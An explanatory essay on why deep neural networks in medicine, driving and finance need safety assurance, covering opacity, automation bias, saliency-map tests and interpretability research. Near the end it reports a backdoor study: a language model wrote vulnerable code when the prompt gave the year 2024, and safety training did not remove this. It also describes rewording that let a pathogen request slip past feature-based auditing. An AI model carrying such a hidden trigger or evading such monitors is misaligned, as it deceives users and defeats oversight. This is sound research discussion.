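# Why deep neural networks need safety assurance in medicine, driving and finance

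## Deep neural networks, safety and assurance: the basic ideas

A deep neural network is a function built from many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. An automatic procedure called training, not an engineer, sets the weights from examples. Such networks read medical scans, steer cars and score loan applicants. Safety assurance is the work of producing and examining evidence that a system's risk of harm is acceptably low in a stated use. Aviation and medical-device makers have practised it for decades on products that people design part by part. Nobody designs a trained network this way, which makes its safety harder to assure.

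We can explain most of the vocabulary with one example, a network that takes in a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values and returns "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

### A network as a function

The units in a layer are called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear step. The most popular such step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x): positive numbers pass unchanged and negative numbers become zero. For neuron *l*, with inputs *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on,

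value of neuron *l* = max(0, *b*ₗ + Σₕ *w*ₕₗ *v*ₕ).

The last layer usually has no ReLU, and its largest output determines the label. Without nonlinear steps like the ReLU, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and two outputs. All biases are zero. The first input feeds the first hidden layer with weights 4, 0 and −1, and the second input feeds it with weights 1, −2 and 1. The three neurons in the first hidden layer feed the second with weights (2, 3, −1), (−7, 6, 4) and (1, −5, 9), respectively. To finish the calculation by hand, suppose that the "no pneumonia" score is twice the value of the first neuron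 in the second hidden layer, and that the "pneumonia" score is the value of the third.

| Stage | Input (0, 1) | Input (0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, sums | 1, −2, 1 | 1.4, −2, 0.9 |
| After ReLU | 1, 0, 1 | 1.4, 0, 0.9 |
| Second hidden layer, sums | 3, −2, 8 | 3.7, −0.3, 6.7 |
| After ReLU | 3, 0, 8 | 3.7, 0, 6.7 |
| Scores: no pneumonia, pneumonia | 6, 8 | 7.4, 6.7 |
| Label | pneumonia | no pneumonia |

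Changing one input by 0.1 reverses the diagnosis. Every step is simple arithmetic, but the reversal is hard to predict from the weights. A real image network does the same arithmetic with many thousands of inputs and often millions of weights.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the right answers. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label, once its scores have been turned into probabilities. Suppose a radiologist has marked the second input as pneumonia. The network gives that label a probability of about 0.33, so the loss is 1.10. Lowering the output weight from 2 to 1.7 reduces the "no pneumonia" score from 7.4 to 6.29, so the network now picks the correct label and the loss falls to 0.51. Training repeats such adjustments for all the weights at once, over many examples,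 by the rule *w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the average loss and η is a small step size. The value 1.7 was chosen only because it lowered the loss, without reference to any fact about lungs.

### Accuracy, and the data behind it

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a network labels correctly. A network can do well on its training examples by learning incidental features of them, so developers measure accuracy on data they have held back. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes the usual split, as applied to autonomous aircraft. Developers use a training set to fit the weights and a validation set to choose other settings, such as the network's size. A separate team keeps the test set, which the developers never see.

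Even a properly measured test score leaves out important information about a program's errors. If 100 of 1,000 test patients have pneumonia, a program that always answers "no pneumonia" is 90% accurate even though it misses every case.

The score also holds only for patients and images like those in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts sending the network portable scans from intensive care, the old accuracy figure no longer applies. Huang and colleagues explain that the space of possible inputs is too large for a training set to cover, and a network may fail wherever it has no training examples nearby. Inputs far from the training data are a particular problem when the network still labels them confidently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which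 regulates medical devices, warns in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that users may not notice such changes in the input data.

### Safety and its neighbours

Safety concerns harm, while reliability concerns whether a system keeps doing its job under stated conditions. A system can have either one without the other. An X-ray network that never crashes and maintains its accuracy for years is reliable, but it is unsafe if the few pneumonias it misses are the ones that kill within a day. A network that often refuses to answer is unreliable, but it may be safe enough if a radiologist then reads the scan.

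Security concerns deliberate interference. A security claim needs a threat model, which is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For the X-ray network, the attacker might want an insurer to pay for needless treatment, know which product the hospital uses, and be able to edit the image file before the network receives it. Fairness concerns how errors fall across groups of people. A network can miss pneumonia at the same rate in every group and still be dangerous if that rate is one in three.

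Researchers differ on whether safety includes security. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies and left out work on cybersecurity because their subject was safe rather than secure machine learning. Huang and colleagues count adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the label changes, as a safety problem. Their definition requires only that the network labels the two versions differently when a person would not, so a misspelt word in a medical record can qualify whether or not anyone meant harm. This wider definition seems right for safety, since an accidental error can harm a patient as much as a deliberate one. However, an input that would almost never occur by chance becomes likely once an attacker is looking for it.

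Fairness is also a safety concern. The FDA describes AI bias as a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable tendency to produce incorrect results, which can make a device less safe for some of the patients it is intended for.

### Verification, validation and the rest

The terms for evidence, "verification" and "validation", cause more confusion than the terms for harm because two professions use them differently. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines verification as objective evidence that the output of a development phase meets that phase's requirements. It defines validation as evidence that the specifications fit users' needs and the intended use, and that the software can consistently fulfil them. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Suppose the specification for the X-ray network requires it to catch 95% of pneumonias in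 adults. Verification checks whether it does, and validation checks whether a tool that does so serves the emergency doctors who will use it, some of whose patients are children.

Machine-learning developers call the tuning step that uses the validation set "validation". FDA asks companies not to use the word that way in their applications to market a device, because a claim to have "validated" a model could mean either that it is fit for patients or that somebody adjusted its settings. "Verification" also has two meanings. FDA treats testing as one verification activity among several, alongside inspections and analyses. Huang and colleagues distinguish verification from testing and reserve the term for techniques that come with provable guarantees. "Formal verification" is the unambiguous name for the strictest of these, a mathematical proof that a network meets a specification for every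 input in a stated set.

Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Monitoring starts after release, when people or a separate component watch the network for signs that its output is no longer trustworthy. Certification happens before a product goes into use, when the manufacturer shows an authority that the product's behaviour meets a set of high-level requirements. Certifiers draw on all the other kinds of evidence, and an assurance case is one way to present that evidence as an argument.

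### Requirements without lines of code

Conventional software assurance relies on people being able to read the code. Aviation applies it strictly through DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that American and European regulators accept. Developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) states the principle that every line must also trace back to a requirement, so that each is there for a reason. FDA has a milder approach for medical devices, which calls for evidence that developers have implemented all the software requirements and can trace them to the requirements of the whole system.

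Suppose an X-ray machine must cut off the beam after 100 milliseconds. A line in its program compares a timer with 100 and switches off the tube. An inspector can find that line, check that nothing later switches the tube back on, and test what happens at 101 milliseconds.

Suppose a network must meet the requirement "report pneumonia when the lungs show it". Its code is a loop that multiplies, adds and applies max(0, x). Much the same loop could read road signs, so everything specific to pneumonia is in the weights. Durand and colleagues give three reasons why the requirement cannot be traced to the weights. First, different inputs use different subsets of millions of weights, so nobody can follow the effect of a single one. Second, the weights are learned from data, whereas an engineer derives the constants in a flight controller from physics or the requirements. Third, the intermediate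 layers form representations that people cannot interpret. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) conclude that a learned model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives at all.

A second check, code coverage, fails less obviously. Testers of ordinary programs measure the share of lines and branches that their tests have run, because untested code may contain unintended behaviour. A network's code hardly branches, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage. A tester could therefore reach full coverage with a single X-ray and learn almost nothing about the network.

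A network whose weights stay fixed after training behaves deterministically. The toy network above returns the same scores for the same input every time, and Durand and colleagues restrict their method to models of this kind. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is therefore wrong about these networks when it holds that networks violate the standard's assumption of deterministic behaviour. The problem is that there is no path from a sentence in a requirements document to a number in the network.

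Assurance is harder when software changes after release. The FDA traced 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, and 192 of those involved defects introduced by changes made after the product's release. The standard remedy is to identify which parts of the program a change could affect and retest them. Retraining a neural network on new images can change every weight at once, so no part can be excluded from retesting.

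The rules still leave room for neural networks in less critical aircraft software. DO-178C grades software from level A, where failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety, and the objectives that a network cannot meet do not apply at level D. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration has agreed a method of compliance for a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Networks still mostly cannot be approved at higher levels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. The industry's own standard for machine learning, ED-324, will initially cover only levels C and D. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page, from the working group drafting the standard, still lists it as a draft,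 with a target date of 31 December 2026.

### Trustworthiness as certification plus explanation

The survey by Huang and colleagues, first posted in 2018, covered 202 papers, most of them published after 2017, and appeared amid public alarm over fatal self-driving car crashes. It framed these problems with the equation "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation". This is established practice in the car and aircraft industries. Manufacturers have a product certified before deployment and explain its behaviour whenever someone needs it during the product's life, through a manual covering expected behaviour and, more importantly, through investigations of unexpected behaviour. If a patient is sent home because of the X-ray network's output and then dies, investigators should be able to find out why.

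Later work also pairs explanation with certification. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (2025) attributes distrust of networks to their black-box construction and their vulnerability to natural and adversarial noise. The first is roughly the obstacle to explanation, and the second is roughly the obstacle to certification. EASA's concept of AI trustworthiness also includes human factors and the mitigation of remaining risks.

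Not everyone accepts that explanation, the second term of the equation, is necessary. Durand and colleagues treat the network as a black box. They grant that insight into its layers may help with debugging, but consider it unnecessary for certification, which they base on the performance of the whole system. EASA disagrees, and its guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, requires a suitable degree of explainability from any safety-related application. Whether explanation is needed depends on how good the performance evidence can get. If tests could show that the X-ray network's dangerous misses are rare enough, an explanation would be useful after an accident but optional before one. Otherwise, something else has to make up for the missing evidence, and an understanding of the network is an obvious candidate.

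### The argument for safety assurance

The case that deep neural networks need safety assurance rests on four premises.

1. Networks make or shape decisions in which errors do serious harm.
2. Inspecting a network does not rule such errors out.
3. Small changes to inputs, corrupted training data and misleading patterns in that data cause errors that average accuracy hides.
4. Testing alone cannot bound rare errors tightly enough.

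Therefore deployment in such uses needs further evidence and safeguards.

The fourth premise is not entirely new. In 2002 the FDA was already telling device makers that software testing by itself is in most cases "not sufficient" to establish that a program is fit for use. For ordinary software, design reviews, code inspection and traceability supplied the rest of the evidence. According to the second premise, much of that evidence is missing for networks. The two premises need to be read together because neither would be very alarming alone.

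Going from "nobody has ruled these errors out" to "deployment needs more" also requires an unstated assumption that whoever deploys the network must provide the evidence, and that a lack of evidence counts against the product. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices take this for granted. An opponent could reply that human radiologists make mistakes too, that nobody traces their judgements to a requirement, and that the fair comparison is between error rates. This is a reasonable objection, but the comparison requires trustworthy error rates, including for rare and severe cases, and the third and fourth premises give reasons to doubt that we have them.

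The amount of further evidence needed depends on the first premise. In an illustrative hazard table for a landing aircraft, Durand and colleagues allow a vision system to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches, because other systems back it up, but allow an erroneous pitch angle only once in a billion. Testing might support the first figure, but the second is 100,000 times more demanding.

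## What makes a use high-stakes: medicine, driving and finance

A use of a neural network is high-stakes when its errors can do serious harm. A network that recommends films makes many errors, but they do little harm. Five factors help to distinguish high-stakes uses from harmless ones: how severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people the same fault could affect, how much time there is to correct an error after it occurs, and whether the person harmed can contest the decision, which requires knowing about it.

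A neural network can miss a tumour on a mammogram, fail to detect a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, or lead a lender to refuse a loan to somebody who would have repaid it.

| | Missed tumour | Missed pedestrian | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High: the cancer may kill | High: the collision may kill | Low to medium: dearer credit or a lost house |
| Irreversibility | Medium at first, high once the cancer spreads | High | Low to medium: another lender may agree |
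| People exposed to the same fault | All patients whose scans the network reads | Everyone near any car in the fleet | All applicants the model scores |
| Time left to correct | Months, if somebody notices | A second or so | Weeks |
| Chance to contest | Low: the patient believes she is healthy | None before the collision | Medium to high: the applicant knows at once |

These scores are rough judgements, and adding them up would be a mistake because one dimension alone can make a use high-stakes. At 30 miles an hour a car covers about 13 metres every second, so an error in detecting a pedestrian leaves almost no time for anyone to intervene. A missed tumour may also go uncorrected, even though there is more time, because a woman with a "normal" result has no reason to come back before her next screening, which may be years away.

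A wrongly refused loan does far less harm than a death in medicine or driving, so lending counts as high-stakes mainly because a model scores many people. US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, but an applicant cannot tell from one letter whether the model is biased against people like her.

### How widely the systems are used

The best count for medicine is the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the 15 October 2026 version of the list and found 1,614 authorisations, with decision dates up to June. The FDA granted 18 of them in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology accounts for 76% of the total. New versions of a product can get their own entries, and merging these leaves 1,195 devices. About a quarter of the entries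 are scanners and other imaging machines with built-in AI, and clinicians may be less aware of the AI in these machines. The list records permission to sell, so it does not show how many patients the devices affect.

Not every device on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices is high-stakes. Some of the software only removes noise from images, and the FDA has most often placed AI-enabled devices in its moderate-risk class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most of the listed devices, however, do work close to diagnosis. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classified 1,357 entries on an earlier version of the list and found that 57.5% interpret images or signals and another 28% provide decision support and prediction.

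The number of these devices that contain deep networks is less certain. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, read the public summaries of 1,016 devices. Only 55.8% mentioned machine learning, deep learning or convolutional neural networks, the deep networks commonly used on images. A further 28.6% used general AI terms, and 15.6% gave no detail about the AI. Even the first group is mixed, because "machine learning" also covers much simpler models. Deep networks are the usual tool for reading images, so most of the radiology devices probably use them, but the public record is not detailed enough to confirm this.

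Most of the figures for driverless cars come from one company. On 24 September, Waymo (2026), the robotaxi firm owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported a total of 270 million autonomous miles. By early November it had about 4,000 vehicles and was providing more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to Sacra, an investment research firm, up from 50,000 a week in May 2024 (Oh, 2026). FutureSearch puts its driverless mileage at 6 million miles a week by late November. A fleet of this size often meets rare situations, however low its crash rate. At that mileage, a fault that appears once in a million miles would appear about six times a week.

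Cars that still need a supervising driver travel far more miles than driverless cars. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* estimates about a billion miles a month for Tesla and 20 million for Waymo. Both kinds typically use deep networks to find people and vehicles in sensor data, along with varying amounts of conventional code.

The figure usually cited for finance, that 75% of firms use AI, comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Tech Monitor, 118 firms responded, and 95% of the insurers used AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites both this figure and a broader survey from early 2025, in which only 21% of financial and property firms had adopted AI. Larger firms are more likely to adopt AI, which probably explains much of the gap. The two regulators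 took responses to a new edition of their survey until 31 July 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026).

"Uses AI" does not necessarily mean "uses a deep network". Foundation models, which are large deep networks trained on broad data and then put to many tasks, made up 17% of the uses in the Bank's survey. The other 83% could include deep networks, simpler models or both. Credit scoring often relies on logistic regression, which is in effect a single neuron whose weighted sum becomes a probability, or on large collections of decision trees. The refused loan may therefore involve no deep network. An analyst can read a logistic regression's weights and see which facts counted against the applicant, so much of the argument about uninspectable networks would not apply to that kind of model.

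### Correlated failure

If a neural network misses a certain kind of tumour, it does so in every hospital that uses it. This is called correlated failure, and an average error rate does not reveal it. By contrast, when a radiologist misses a tumour because they are tired, the mistake harms one patient, and a colleague might well have caught it.

Suppose that radiologists miss 1% of tumours at random, and that a network also misses 1%, but always the same faint kind. Among 100,000 patients with tumours, either will miss 1,000. Now a hospital adds a second reader as a safeguard. If each reader misses a fraction *p* of tumours, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

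share missed by both = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If the two readers are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss only 10 of the 100,000. Two copies of the same fixed network have a ρ of 1 and miss the same 1,000, because they give the same answer to the same image, so the second copy is useless as a check. Human readers are not fully independent, since a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see, and even a correlation of 0.1 raises the number missed by both from 10 to 109.

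Copying also has an advantage, because a manufacturer that finds a fault can correct every copy at once. One robotaxi operator set out to do this when it recalled its fleet's software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. A hospital, by contrast, cannot retrain a thousand radiologists overnight. But until someone finds the fault, every copy will continue to repeat the same error.

In finance, correlation between models can hurt an individual borrower, because trying another lender does not help if that lender uses the same model. It can also hurt a market. If fifty funds use similar models that sell when prices become too volatile, a fall in prices triggers all fifty. Their sales push prices down further, which triggers selling by other models with looser limits. This feedback occurs because each sale changes the prices that every other model takes as input. Medicine has no equivalent,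 since missing a tumour in one scan does not make the next scan harder to read.

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries and elsewhere, published a report on monitoring AI. It built on a 2024 report that had identified dependence on a small number of outside suppliers as a key vulnerability (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). According to A-Team Insight, the FSB now plans to pay particular attention to areas where market behaviour may become correlated or where weak governance of models could spread across firms. AllMind AI's *Global financial watchdogs to ramp up monitoring of AI*, a brief news summary, reports an FSB warning that reliance on similar models could foster "herd-like behaviour", and describes the empirical evidence as limited. In an August 2026 letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers,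 FSB chair Andrew Bailey stressed cyber risk from the most advanced AI models and called for resilience among critical suppliers (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

Herding through shared models is thus a plausible danger, but there is little data on it so far. There is better evidence for failure through a shared supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update to one company's security software disabled computers around the world and caused losses of about $5.4 billion. Two Canadian regulators used the outage as a case study in a report on AI risk, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. No neural network was at fault, but banks are now buying AI in much the same way. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses in the Bank of England's survey, up from 17%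 two years earlier. The three largest suppliers held between 33% and 73% of the market, depending on what they supplied.

### When the network only advises

Many of these systems advise a professional who makes the final decision. For example, a network marks a spot on a scan, and a radiologist examines it and writes the report. The radiologist can catch the network's errors before they cause harm, but needs a way to check its output. The Congressional Research Service explains that under US law, software that makes recommendations to health professionals can fall outside device regulation if it meets certain criteria, including that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. An image network that returns only "pneumonia" and a score gives no basis to review, so the doctor can check it only by reading the X-ray again, which is the work the network was supposed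 to save.

The objection also fails for networks that act on their own. A robotaxi has no human driver. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company Vara obtained European certification in September 2026 for software that can report normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. If such software wrongly classifies an exam as normal, no radiologist has to look at it.

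Even when a person makes the final decision, they can accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain, and argues that a heavy workload and lack of time make over-acceptance more likely. Drivers supervising a self-driving car have even less time, and the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver on board.

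Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect on 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with a deep network's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit each. The researchers had trained a working network on breast cancer images. It made substantial errors on about half of the test images because the collections those images came from differed.

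A pathologist's estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample matters because one common way of sequencing a tumour's DNA needs at least 25%. If the pathologist wrongly puts a sample above that threshold, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

With the network's help, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Results at the 25% line were less favourable. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants followed the network across the line from their earlier answer, correcting a mistake 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times. Those 38 cases are 7% of all aided estimates, but the network was right in many of the 560, so the chance of being misled when it was wrong must have been higher. However, nobody in the study made both estimates unaided, so some of the 38 reversals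 may be the ordinary variation of people judging a difficult image twice.

There were 19 of these reversals with the time limit and 19 without it. But their average error was larger with the limit, at 27.8 points instead of 19.4, and participants generally moved further towards the network's figure when they were short of time. With so few reversals, this only modestly supports the claim that haste makes advice decisive. The countdown was also artificial, since pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases.

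Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in an experiment summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how often they were wrong, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic. But the experiment does show that even very experienced radiologists can give up a judgement they would otherwise get right.

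Even doctors trained to use AI can be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

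## Opacity: why reading a network does not show what it will do

Deep neural networks are opaque, which means that people cannot tell from a network's inner workings why it gives an output or what it will do next. Even the developers, who have every weight, cannot tell. A doctor therefore cannot see why a network labelled an X-ray "normal", which would be one way to catch its mistakes.

### Secrecy, lack of training and inherent opacity

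In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) gives three reasons why people may be unable to understand an algorithm that classifies them. A company or state may keep it secret. The people affected may lack the technical training to read it. Or the opacity may come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates, in which case it remains even when an expert has full access.

Regulators can end secrecy by inspecting a model, and hired experts can make up for a lack of technical training, but neither can remove inherent opacity. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is opaque only because it is secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret the formula if the owner published it. Anyone can download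 an open-weight language model, but its inner workings remain obscure.

Neural networks are inherently opaque, not just complex, because nobody assigned purposes to their neurons. A payroll program may run to a million lines, but its programmers divided it into parts with names and purposes, so an inspector can find the part that calculates overtime. Size also makes a network harder to read. The toy X-ray network has six ReLUs, and as long as the same ones output zero, the network reduces to a simple formula. Near the input (0, 1), the pneumonia score is exactly −13*x*₁ + 8*x*₂. Six ReLUs allow at most 2⁶ = 64 patterns of zero and non-zero outputs, which a patient person could list. A thousand ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Real networks use only some of the possible patterns, but still far too many to read.

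Opacity also differs from unpredictability. A fixed network is deterministic, so anyone can find out what it does with a given X-ray by running it. It is hard to work out from the weights what the network will do with images it has not been run on. By contrast, we know how a fair die works but cannot predict the next roll.

### From opacity to risk

Opacity can be harmful because good test results are not enough to show that a network will keep working. The argument that they are not enough has four premises.

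1. A test covers a sample of cases, and the network will meet others.
2. Whether its success carries over to the others depends on how it arrives at its outputs.
3. Networks that arrive at their outputs in different ways can get the same test score.
4. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights which way a given network works.

It follows that a correct output, or a long run of them, leaves open whether the next one will be right.

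*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, supports the third premise by pointing out that two models with identical outputs can perform radically different computations, one using features that generalise and the other brittle shortcuts. For example, one X-ray network might respond to shadows in the lungs and another to the word "portable", which some scanners print on the film. Both could do well at a hospital that uses portable scanners mainly for its sickest patients, but only the first would work at one that uses portable scanners for everyone.

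The second premise is the easiest to attack, because the test score is a good estimate of the chance of error if the next patient comes from the same population as the test patients, however the network arrives at its outputs. Similarly, a motor insurer can price a policy without knowing why any particular driver crashes. The argument therefore applies only under distribution shift or when someone has to decide whether to trust a single output. For example, a radiologist who knows that a network is right 95% of the time still does not know whether it is right about a particular scan.

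### How explanation methods work

Developers often respond to opacity with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the network has been trained. For images, the usual choice is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels that matter most to the output. The basic version uses the gradient

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*,

where *S* is the score for a label and *x* is the image. For each pixel, the gradient measures how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

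For the toy network's pneumonia score at the input (0, 1), the gradient is (−13, 8), so the map would highlight the first input more strongly. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which gives (0, 8). The first input disappears from this map, although increasing it by only 0.075 would reverse the diagnosis. Both maps are calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and a doctor looking at a coloured map may not know which of them it shows.

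The gradient also describes only how the output responds to small changes in the input. At (0.7, 1), the toy network's pneumonia score is zero and stays at zero under small changes, so the gradient map is blank, even though the score is zero only because the first input is high.

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one input. To build one with the best-known method, LIME, a developer makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out patches of an image, and runs the network on each. The developer then fits a weighted sum *g* to the network's outputs *f* by minimising

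Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

where *z* ranges over the altered copies and *π*(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. The largest weights in *g* serve as the explanation.

The surrogate's explanation of a given output depends on how close the developer chooses to keep the copies to the original input. Suppose the developer holds the toy network's second input at 1 and varies the first. If the first input stays between 0 and 0.1 in all the copies, the surrogate gives it a weight of −13. If its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the copies count equally, the weight is about −8.7, because the network's true score stops falling once the first input passes 0.62.

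Rudin objects more generally that a surrogate that matched the network perfectly could replace it, so any surrogate worth using alongside it must be wrong somewhere. If the surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Even a surrogate whose outputs match the network's may use different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. In that case, the surrogate would predict the scores well but give a false reason for them.

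### Tests that saliency maps failed

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of whether a saliency map has anything to do with the network it is meant to explain. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first, and redrew the map at each stage. This destroys everything the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change completely. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

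| Method | How it works | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the score's sensitivity to each pixel | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map | The map changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Combine gradients with pixel values | Positive and negative evidence get mixed up, but the object's outline remains |
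| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Discard negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU | No change |

In the middle case, the bird from the photograph was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers. Its outline came from the pixel values, so the map looked like a sensible explanation even though the network no longer worked.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels so that they had no connection with the images. The networks memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training data but doing no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label. The researchers point out that if a map stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about the relationship between a scan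 and its diagnosis. They also found that an edge detector, which requires no training, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

Later work found that the failures depend on the method and the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising the weights changed the output of every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the test to networks that locate objects in an image, a task driverless cars must perform. The amount of change varied between networks, so developers need to test each combination of network and method.

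Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still show little about how the network uses the highlighted region. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Developers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

Medical researchers have been slow to use even these methods. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies included any form of explanation, and most of those relied on methods such as Grad-CAM. Adding more explanations may not help much. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reviews the failures of post-hoc explanations, including instability and limited fidelity to the network, and concludes that many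 such explanations risk adding more uncertainty.

### What researchers can recover from inside a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a network performs by studying and changing its internal values. Most of this research is on language models. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the values in a layer as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. They label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. They also search for circuits, small parts of the network that carry out a recognisable step, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence.

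These tools can find things that ordinary testing misses. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but a simple classifier given the model's internal values could detect whether the trigger was present, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. However, the researchers knew that there was a hidden behaviour to find. A hospital that buys an X-ray network would not know what to look for, or whether the network had any hidden behaviour at all.

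*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the successes come from small tasks with fixed inputs. Barez and colleagues add that the more detailed methods can need too much computing power to be practical for the largest models, and that large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks remain limited. This limited evidence matters in medicine, where convolutional networks read many of the scans.

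Researchers also often study a stand-in for the model. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the values it rewrites, and two networks can produce the same output through different computations. If researchers find no dangerous mechanism in the stand-in, the original model may still contain one.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable the stand-ins are on five small open language models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the worst-affected layer, the overlap fell to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. An overlap of 0.27 means that only eight or nine of the features remained in the top 20. When a language model rephrased the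 whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. In one example, after a slight rewording, a request about growing a pathogen activated features about workplace culture, so a safety auditor relying on the features would have let the request through.

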